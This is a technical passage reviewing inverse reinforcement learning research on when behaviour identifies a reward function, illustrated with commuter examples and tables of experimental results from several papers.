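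Cao and colleagues prove that, under the MCE model with deterministic transitions, behaviour determines a reward that depends only on the state, up to a constant, if and only if all the states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links joins them.

Someone who works every day and relaxes every evening fails this test. If we add 10 to the reward of every daytime state and subtract $10/\gamma$ from the reward of every evening state, she will behave exactly as before. Her choices of jobs and hobbies therefore can't show whether she values her work or her evenings more.

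### When the likely set is too small

Suppose a commuter chooses each morning between staying at home, which is worth 0, and taking a bus that reaches the office 80% of the time and otherwise brings her back. Taking the bus is worth $x$ if she reaches the office and $y$ if she doesn't. About 60% of commuters care only about the ride itself, so $x = y$ for them, and the learner assumes that $x = y$ for everyone. The guaranteed success rate is then 60%.

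The other 40% want to get to work and hate wasted trips, with $x = 2$ and $y = -3$. Boarding is worth $0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 3 = 1$ to them, so at $\beta = 1$ they take the bus on about 73% of mornings, and the learner infers that $x = y = 1$. If the service gets worse and only half the buses get through, the learner will still recommend boarding, which is wrong for all of these commuters because boarding is now worth −0.5 to them.

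Watching more commuters on the original service would not reveal a mistaken inference, because whatever the boarding rate, some reward with $x = y$ fits it perfectly. The fit would be just as good if only 1% of commuters had such rewards.

Some assumptions are easier to check, such as the assumption that the reward depends only on the state. Such a reward has one number for each state, and how often the agent takes each action must follow from these numbers. Cao and colleagues show that this is possible only if a system of equations, usually with many more equations than unknowns, has a solution. If there is no solution, the observer knows that her assumption is wrong.

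### Restricted rewards and a wrong behavioural model

Restricting the set of possible rewards helps less when the learner assumes a behavioural model $f$ but the behaviour comes from another rule $g$. Skalse and Abate show (Theorem 82) that if $f$ is robust to $g$ for all rewards, it remains robust on any smaller set, unless $f$ and $g$ coincide on that set, in which case there is no error to tolerate.

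The theorem also works in the other direction. If $f$ is robust to $g$ on the smaller set and has no counterexamples of its own among all rewards, then $g$ matches, on that set, some rule that $f$ is robust to for all rewards. The restriction therefore creates no new kind of harmless error, though it may exclude the rewards for which an error does harm. The restriction can make a larger difference if $f$ has counterexamples among all rewards but none in the smaller set.

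For a Boltzmann learner that needs the full ranking of policies, a wrong $\beta$ is the only error that is harmless for every reward, but other errors can be harmless for some rewards. Suppose commuters wrongly believe that the bus gets through only half the time, while the learner assumes they know the true figure, 80%. If the commuters care only about arriving, so that $y = 0$, they act as though boarding were worth $0.5x$, and the learner infers an arrival reward of $0.5x/0.8 = 0.625x$. A wrong $\beta$ would have had the same effect, so the ranking is still correct.

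But if $x = 2$ and $y = -3$, the rumour makes boarding seem worth −0.5. The learner concludes that these commuters are better off at home, even though the real bus would be worth 1 to them.

### Watching the same agent in a second environment

The bus commuter's behaviour is ambiguous because it gives one equation for two unknown rewards. If the observer also sees her on a line where half the buses get through, there is a second equation:

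$$0.8x + 0.2y = 1, \qquad 0.5x + 0.5y = -0.5.$$

The first equation comes from boarding on 73% of mornings and the second from boarding on 38%. The only solution is $x = 2$ and $y = -3$, so the observer needs no assumption about what commuters tend to want.

Cao and colleagues work out when this succeeds for MCE agents whose rewards depend on the state and action. Every reward that fits a policy $\pi$ has the form

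$$R(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s'),$$

where $v(s)$ can be any number for each state. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ entries and the policy supplies $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves $n$ free.

A second environment adds $n$ unknowns, but both formulas must give the same reward, which makes $nk$ equations in $2n$ unknowns. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition for success. Identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn the true reward into the same new reward, ignoring changes that only add a constant.

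*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a computable test of whether two policies identify the reward. For each action $a$, the observer places $I - \gamma_1 T^1_a$ beside $I - \gamma_2 T^2_a$, where $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ are the action's transition matrices in the two environments, and then stacks the resulting blocks. The two policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the stacked matrix has rank $2n-1$, where $n$ is the number of states.

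If only the discount factor differs, this is the same condition under which a single environment identifies a state-only reward. A second discount factor therefore doesn't help identify the reward of the worker whose days and evenings alternate. The test is also easier to pass if the reward must be a combination of a few known features, so an assumption about rewards can replace some of the data.

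If an exogenous variable changes regardless of what the agent does, observing any number of experts can't reveal how the reward depends on it. For example, a commuter who loves sunshine will behave exactly like one who doesn't, because neither can change the weather. This ambiguity doesn't matter when planning her trips, but it would matter when deciding whether she should move somewhere sunnier.

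However, an observer may not need to identify the whole reward. The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that linearly independent transition matrices across environments guarantee transfer even when some ambiguity about the reward remains.

### How different the environments must be

With finite data, two environments can pass the rank test and still be too similar to be useful. Cao and colleagues warn that if the environments give nearly the same equations, small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

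Suppose the observer's estimate of what boarding is worth can be off by 0.05 on each line. If 80% of buses get through on one line and 50% on the other, her estimate of $x - y$ can be off by $0.1/0.3$, or about 0.33. With 80% and 79%, the estimate can be off by $0.1/0.01 = 10$, twice the true difference of 5. Even a standard error of 0.05 requires about 2,000 mornings on each line.

A perfectly rational commuter gives less information. She always boards if $px + (1-p)y$ is positive, where $p$ is the proportion of buses that get through, and never if it is negative. The observer can discover by trying many lines that she switches at $p = 0.6$. This determines the ratio of $x$ to $y$ but not their size.

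The observer must also be sure that the reward is the same in both environments, which is a stronger assumption when she watches different people. Suppose the commuter on the reliable line has $x = 2$ and $y = -3$, while the one on the unreliable line has $x = 4$ and $y = 0$. Boarding is worth 1 to the first and 2 to the second. If the observer treats them as one person, she will infer that $x$ is about 0.3 and $y$ about 3.7, as if the commuter took the bus in the hope of being brought home. This reward fits both boarding values exactly, even though it describes neither commuter. A third line would give another equation, which could expose the mistake.

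Demonstrators may also differ in skill. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that all demonstrators share a reward and that the observer knows a limit on how far each falls short of the optimum. The method keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator is within its limit, so adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set.

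The set of possible rewards is sure to shrink if the new demonstrator acts close to optimally and spends enough time on state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators haven't covered. For example, if they have covered 50 pairs and she spends 20% of her discounted time on others, the set shrinks if she falls short of optimal by less than $0.2/50 = 0.004$, on a scale where all the rewards add up to 1. But a constant reward stays in the set however many demonstrators the observer watches, so the algorithm still needs a rule for avoiding it.

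### Asking as well as watching

An observer who can ask questions may not need a second environment. If the bus commuter says how strongly she prefers arriving to being brought back, the observer learns $x - y$ and can combine it with $0.8x + 0.2y = 1$ to find both rewards.

Other ambiguities remain after such questions. Skalse and Abate prove that even all preferences between lotteries over trips that begin in the same state determine the reward only up to potential shaping and positive scaling. In the café example without lingering, every comparison between trips from home depends on $x + 0.9y$, so these comparisons can't separate the reward for going to the café from the reward for leaving it. Asking the commuter to compare a morning that starts at the café with one that starts at home would separate them.

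*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares several kinds of feedback by the volume of reward functions that each leaves possible. Demonstrations leave the smallest volume after five queries of each kind, because each one implies that the demonstrated action is at least as good as every alternative, but comparisons between trajectories leave the smallest when queries are unlimited. The paper also shows that feedback from a single environment leaves some ambiguity, however much of it there is.

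The paper's method first chooses informative environments, then chooses informative queries within them that use little of the budget. With the same budget, it leads to lower regret in new environments than choosing uniformly. But it is designed for a teacher who already knows the reward, whereas an observer has to guess which queries will be useful.

What can be inferred about the reward depends on the kind of feedback. In a grid world, *MAVRL* (2026) finds that demonstrations provide little information about places the expert never visits, while a model trained on preferences can overestimate the reward of places she only passes through. Ratings locate the goal but provide little information about its surroundings, and stop signals mark places to avoid. A model trained on all four kinds of feedback closely recovers the true reward.

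### Choosing which environments to observe

Demonstrations are often hard to collect, but changing the environment may be easy. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose the environment in which it next observes the expert. The algorithm first goes through each available environment to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly chooses the environment where behaviour is most sensitive to the parts of the reward that are most uncertain.

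The experiment tested this with simulated experts who follow the MCE model. The table shows the worst loss, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. In one set of ten training environments, all pairs differ by about the same amount, and in the other, some pairs differ much more than others.

| Where the learner watches the expert | Evenly different set | Unevenly different set |
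|---|---|---|
| One environment only | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Active choice after a first round of all environments | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Active choice from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |

In the set of evenly different environments, nearly all the improvement comes from using several of them, and choosing among them adds little. Choice matters more when some environments are nearly redundant. With 100 random mazes, active choice from the start did as well after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. Active choice often picked mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal and wandered aimlessly, which showed that all the squares she could reach were equally rewarding.

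The theoretical guarantee covers only the version with the initial phase. After that phase, the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many environments there are. The learner may incur a further loss in a new environment, depending on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. Villin and colleagues prove a bound on this loss that grows with the square of the largest reward size the learner allows, and more demonstrations from the same environments can't reduce it. For those parts, the learner still depends on its inductive bias, and its success still depends on $D$.

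## What experiments on sampled rewards show

In experiments with simulated agents, researchers choose the true-reward distribution $D$, so they can compare each learned reward with the true one. The results depend on $D$, the algorithm's prior, the test environment, and what counts as an error.

### Gaussian rewards and a uniform prior

Ramachandran and Amir generated random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and drew each state's reward independently from the same normal distribution. They simulated one agent that had nearly finished learning the optimal policy and another that planned slightly too few steps ahead. Their Bayesian algorithm assumed a uniform prior, so $Q$ differed from $D$. In the training environment, it learned rewards much closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did, and following its learned policy lost much less value. They published these results only as graphs.

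This comparison does not isolate the effect of the prior. The Bayesian algorithm also allowed for mistakes by the agent, whereas Ng and Russell's algorithm looks for a reward that makes the behaviour optimal, and both agents made mistakes. The plain distance between rewards is also a poor measure of error, since a reward and its double can be far apart even though they make the same behaviour optimal.

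One of their tests compared rewards within an ambiguity class. For an MDP with 16 states, they plotted the sampled rewards that had led to the same trajectory beside samples from the algorithm's posterior, for two arbitrary states. The two sets of points looked alike. But under both the normal and uniform distributions, the rewards of different states are independent and interchangeable, so this test could not reveal the kind of error that matters in the three-action example, where most people who choose $a$ prefer $b$ to $c$.

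"Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning" also tests its algorithm with a uniform, a Gaussian and an Ising prior on adventure games, generated by filling dungeons with objects from a database of common-sense knowledge. The Ising prior, which links the rewards of neighbouring states, gave clearly smaller reward errors than the other two. This shows that a prior can help when it matches the games. The paper does not test games in which neighbouring states have unrelated rewards, where the same prior could increase the errors.

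The result may depend on the reward at which the search starts, as well as on the prior and the data. When Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tried Ramachandran and Amir's method, this starting reward mattered most, and the method improved on it only slightly, though consistently. Ramachandran and Amir left open how well a learned reward would work under different dynamics.

### Demonstrators whose mistakes reveal more

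In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) gave the learner the best possible prior, the distribution from which the true reward functions were drawn. They used 20 random MDPs with ten states and two actions. Three states could carry a reward, each with one of four values, so there were 64 possible reward functions. The learner computed its posterior exactly. Its score was the log-loss, a penalty of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability it gave to the true reward function. If all 64 reward functions are equally likely, a learner that ignores the behaviour has a log-loss of $\ln 64 \approx 4.16$.

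One study simulated a rational agent and eight kinds of irrational agent, and told the learner which kind it was observing. After 30 actions, seven of the eight irrational kinds revealed more about the reward than the rational agent did in at least one setting. The exception was an agent with a distorted view of the size of gains and losses. The most revealing agent was an over-optimistic one, followed by one that treated every possible outcome of an action as almost equally likely, and then a Boltzmann-rational agent with $\beta = 10$.

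The statistical test used the best setting for each kind of agent, which favours the irrational agents. Many other settings made inference worse. But the basic effect, which makes Boltzmann behaviour more informative than optimal behaviour, is that a rational agent may act the same way under many rewards, while an agent who makes mistakes may act differently under each.

They then tested this in a driving simulator. A driver wants to merge into the right lane while staying close to a target speed, and the learner has to infer which of four possible weights she puts on speed. The drivers planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead. A second algorithm, which returns a single reward, had to recover a weight of 1. They measured its cosine similarity, which is 1 if the learned reward points in the same direction as the true one, and its return, which is 1 for optimal driving and 0 for going straight ahead at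 constant speed.

| Steps planned ahead | Log-loss | Cosine similarity | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The log-losses can be reproduced by counting how many of the four weights lead to each behaviour. If all four lead to the same behaviour, the loss is $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$. If three lead to one behaviour and the fourth to another, it is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.824$. If they split into two pairs, it is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. These values almost exactly match the rows for 7, 5 and 3 steps, respectively. Chan and colleagues also report that drivers planning 7 steps ahead all behaved much the same way, while the others showed two kinds of behaviour.

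By this count, the best possible success rate at identifying a driver's weight is 25% for drivers who plan 7 steps ahead and 50% for the others. Both figures depend on the four weights being equally common. If 90% of drivers had the same weight, a learner given this information would be right at least 90% of the time at any planning horizon, and short-sighted planning could raise its success rate by at most ten percentage points.

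The return is a poor measure of the learned reward's quality. With 7 steps, the learned reward had a cosine similarity of only 0.35 to the true reward, but optimising it in the same merging task still achieved 86% of the possible improvement. With 3 steps, the learned reward was nearly identical to the true one, yet optimising it achieved less than optimising the reward learned with 5 steps. The algorithm also started its search at the true weights, which are unknown outside a simulation.

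### When the learner has the wrong model

The learner did far worse when it wrongly assumed Boltzmann behaviour. Chan and colleagues found that in some cases it would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its prior. This happens when the learner becomes confident in the wrong reward. Their gridworld had 25 possible rewards, so a learner that gives each the same probability has a log-loss of $\ln 25 \approx 3.2$. One that gives the true reward a probability of 1% has a log-loss of 4.6.

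In one example, a short-sighted agent walks to a small nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one. A learner that assumes Boltzmann behaviour concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger. A correct prior doesn't prevent this error, but a roughly correct behavioural model often does. In many cases, assuming the right kind of irrationality with the wrong parameter setting worked better than assuming Boltzmann behaviour.

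Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the behavioural model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. With continuous actions, for any data set and any assumed model, there is a human policy arbitrarily close to the model for which the squared error in the reward parameters is more than half the largest possible.

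The proof changes the human's policy only near the actions that the observer saw. Suppose the observer sees one action, a number between 0 and 1. The human behaves as the model predicts unless her reward parameter is almost zero, in which case she is vastly more likely than the model predicts to choose an action in a tiny interval around the observed one. This reverses what the observer should infer from that action, but the interval is so narrow that her overall policy hardly changes.

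Hong and colleagues consider such a human unlikely, and they also prove a reassuring result. If $\theta^*$ is the true parameter, $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, $\pi^*$ the human's policy and $\tilde\pi$ the assumed one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big],$$

where the right-hand side averages over the states that the human visits. The result requires the log-probability of every action to be a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, with curvature at least $c$. Roughly, if raising a parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. They give a simple navigation problem in which this fails.

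This result does not conflict with Skalse and Abate's negative theorems, because it assumes that the data identify the true parameter. The curvature condition itself rules out ambiguity within the chosen family of rewards. If two parameter values produced the same policy, every action would be more probable at their midpoint, and the probabilities there would add up to more than 1, which is impossible. The theorem therefore limits the damage from a wrong behavioural model when there is no ambiguity for $D$ to affect.

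The experiments have the same restriction, since each leaves only one number in the reward function unknown. In three gridworlds, the unknown is the value of a distant goal, which is greater than 1, the value of a nearer stopping point. The simulated humans either underestimate the chance of slipping or care too little about the future. In the game Lunar Lander, the unknown is the horizontal position of the landing pad, and the simulated humans misjudge the power of the engines or are still learning to play. In all these cases, small errors in the behavioural model were accompanied by small errors in the inferred reward.

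They also recorded ten people playing a version of Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the pad. The error in the inferred position fell as the researchers moved the assumed model from near-optimal play towards the imitation policy.

These results are encouraging about the biases tested, but the theoretical bounds can be very loose. If a human uses a discount factor of 0.8 and the learner assumes 0.9, the bound on the average divergence is 50 nats when there are five actions and rewards are at most 1. A learner that assumed all five actions were equally likely would be off by at most $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$ nats. Hong and colleagues measure errors in the reward parameters because, as they note, a small difference between rewards can cause a large loss in some new environments.

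### Simulations with a single chosen case

In 2025, Lazzati and Metelli illustrated reward centroids with simulations that did not randomly sample true rewards. They chose an expert's policy on a ten-by-ten grid, then planned with the centroid in a second grid where the arrow actions move the agent in the opposite direction. In one case, the expert moves right for a few steps and stops, and the discount factor is 0.7 in the first grid and 0.7 or 0.95 in the second. In another, the expert acts noisily and the discount factor changes from 0.9 to 0.7 or 0.99. Some versions also forbid certain squares.

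The resulting policies repeated the expert's actions as far as possible. They resembled a policy designed to match how often the expert visited each state, except that they gave equal weight to every state she had visited. These simulations have no true reward, so they can't show whether the expert would have wanted her actions repeated in a world where left means right.

Lazzati and Metelli's simulation of worst-case estimation uses one true reward, which they set by hand. A person named Alice values a ball at 0.7, a square at 0.1 and a triangle at 0.2 on a three-lane road. The learner has to estimate how much more she values always steering right than always steering left. It has one demonstration, two comparisons of policies and three comparisons of trajectories to work from.

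The algorithm estimated 0.20, the midpoint of the range consistent with the evidence. The true answer was 0.39, so the estimate was off by 0.19, well within the guaranteed maximum error of 0.82. The midpoint's average advantage over an arbitrary choice depends on $D$. If the true answers were spread evenly over the range, the midpoint would be off by 0.41 on average, and an independent random choice from the same range would be off by 0.55.

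### Learning a prior from other agents

An algorithm could also learn its prior instead of having the designer choose it. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, treat each demonstration as coming from an agent with its own reward, drawn from an unknown distribution. The learner starts with a hyperprior, which is a prior over such distributions, and updates it on all the demonstrations together, so what it learns from one agent affects what it infers about the next. Later meta-IRL methods also learn from demonstrations of many tasks without knowing the rewards.

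If everyone acts in the same environment, such a learner can find out how common each behaviour is but not how rewards vary among people who behave alike, so its estimate of that variation still depends on the hyperprior. Observing people in different environments can provide the missing information, even if the learner sees each person in only one of them.

Suppose commuters value reaching the office at $x$ and being brought back home at $y$, where $x$ and $y$ follow a joint normal distribution in the population. On a line where a proportion $p$ of buses get through, a commuter's boarding rate reveals her expected value of boarding, $px + (1-p)y$. An observer who watches many commuters on one line learns the mean and variance of this value. Two lines with different $p$ are enough to find the means of $x$ and $y$, and three are enough to find their variances and covariance as well.

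For example, data from the three lines might show that $x$ averages 2 with a standard deviation of 1, $y$ averages −3 with a standard deviation of 2, and the two are independent. If a new commuter on the line with $p = 0.8$ values boarding at 2, the best estimate of her rewards is $x = 3$ and $y = -2$. This works only if the commuters on each line are a random sample of the same population. If people who hate wasted trips avoid the unreliable line, the learned prior will be wrong.

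### Training on known rewards

Known rewards give more direct evidence about how rewards vary within an ambiguity class. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with the true rewards. One part of the network summarises the task from a set of demonstrations, and another uses the summary to predict the reward of any state. They assume no rule about how people turn rewards into behaviour, so the demonstrations can include gestures or systematic mistakes.

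The network is trained to minimise the squared error of its predicted rewards. The expected error is lowest when it predicts the mean of the true rewards among agents who behave alike, and planning with this mean gives the lowest average regret. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data the network's predictions converge to this mean and the resulting policies approach the best possible average return, which is what they mean by Bayes-optimal.

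The proof requires bounded returns, continuous rewards, a network that can represent the correct answer, and training that finds the best possible fit. It also requires the labelled states to cover the whole state space and the training examples to come from the true joint distribution of behaviour and rewards, which amounts to assuming that the training set reflects $D$.

The experiments tested the method on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a random goal or move an object to one. A score of 1 means reaching the goal, and 0 means getting no closer than at the start. In the hardest demonstrations of each task, the arm circled a wrong position. The last row of the table gives the scores of policies trained on the true reward.

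| Training tasks | Labelled states per task | Reaching | Moving an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 80 | 10,000 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 1,280 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 1,280 | 10,000 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| True reward known | – | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The three imitation methods tested scored 0 or less on both tasks. The paper's method still scored 0.82 at moving an object when the demonstrator only gestured towards the goal and never picked anything up. On an older gridworld benchmark, after training on 5,000 pairs of policies and rewards, it recovered nearly all the available reward when learning from each of six kinds of biased demonstrator, and from noisy versions of them.

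Its failures came mostly from gaps in the labelled states. If those states left out places a policy might explore, the network could mistakenly predict high rewards there, and the policy would learn to go there.

### Test rewards from a different distribution

The proof does not cover a change in the distribution of rewards between training and use, but the success-rate formula shows its effect. Suppose the network learns from a town where 90% of people who choose $a$ prefer $b$ to $c$. For these people, the network will predict average rewards of 2, 0.9 and 0.1 for $a$, $b$ and $c$. In a town where only 10% of people who choose $a$ prefer $b$ to $c$, it will still pick $b$ for them when $a$ is unavailable, and will be right one time in ten. More data from the first town will not help, because it will only bring the predictions closer to the same averages.

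Changing how common each behaviour is does less harm. If fewer people in the second town choose $a$, but 90% of those who do still prefer $b$, the same prediction remains the best. The theorem gives no guarantee for behaviour that never occurs in the training data.

A change in the demonstrators can be just as damaging. In one experiment, Schwarzer and colleagues had demonstrators reach for the mirror image of the goal, and the network learned to correct for this. But a demonstrator who reaches straight for a goal on the left looks the same as one who reaches for the mirror image of a goal on the right. A network trained only on mirrored demonstrations would therefore send the arm to the wrong side whenever a demonstrator reached straight for the goal.

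### A test that varies the population

Ramachandran and Amir varied the prior, Chan and colleagues varied the agent's irrationality, Hong and colleagues varied the error in the behavioural model, and Schwarzer and colleagues varied the demonstrations and the amount of data. None of these comparisons keeps the algorithm fixed while changing the distribution of true rewards among agents who behave alike, though the theory suggests a simple way to do this.

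The experimenter first samples a true reward and computes the policy it produces, then generates other rewards that produce the same policy. For a noisy agent, one can add potential shaping with random potentials or redistribute reward over successor states. For an optimal agent, one can also change the rewards of actions the agent avoids, as long as those actions remain suboptimal. Recomputing the policy for each generated reward checks that the behaviour is the same.

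The tester then runs the algorithm on this behaviour. The algorithm returns the same reward whichever rival is the true one, so one run is enough. To simulate a new population, the tester only has to change the weight of each rival when averaging the errors.

The learned reward then has to be tested in new environments where the rival rewards favour different actions. Chan and colleagues use a set of such environments in a proof. Their agent gets $\theta$, a whole number of at least 1, for one action and −1 for another. She always takes the first, so her behaviour reveals nothing else about $\theta$. In a new environment, she chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that pays $\theta$ with probability $2/7$ and −1 otherwise. The gamble is better exactly when $\theta$ is 3 or more, and other thresholds can be tested by changing the probability.

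In a small example, the commuter has no option of lingering. Driving to the office is worth 5, and her rewards for going to the café and leaving it satisfy $x + 0.9y = 5.6$. Four candidates for $(x, y)$ are (0, 6.2), (2, 4), (5.6, 0) and (11, −6). Gradient ascent from zero returns (3.1, 2.8), while a second algorithm picks the most probable reward under the Laplace prior, (5.6, 0). At the original discount factor of 0.9, both algorithms recommend the café and neither loses any reward, so a test in the training environment can't distinguish them.

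At a discount factor of 0.5, gradient ascent leads to advice to drive, and the Laplace prior leads to advice to visit the café. The table gives the average regret for three populations, each described by the shares of the rivals in the order above. It then gives the highest regret for any single rival.

| Population | Gradient ascent | Laplace prior | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 40%, 10%, 0% | 0.06 | 1.34 | 0.06 |
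| 25% each | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 10%, 10%, 70%, 10% | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Worst rival | 3.00 | 1.89 | 1.16 |

Each algorithm outperforms the other in some population. The last column separates the algorithm's mistakes from the effect of ambiguity. Choosing the café at random on about 61% of mornings minimizes worst-case regret.

A full test would repeat this for many behaviours and report the average and worst regret within each ambiguity class, because an average over all classes can hide a class in which the algorithm nearly always fails. The test also needs a stated limit on the size of rewards, as any worst-case method does.
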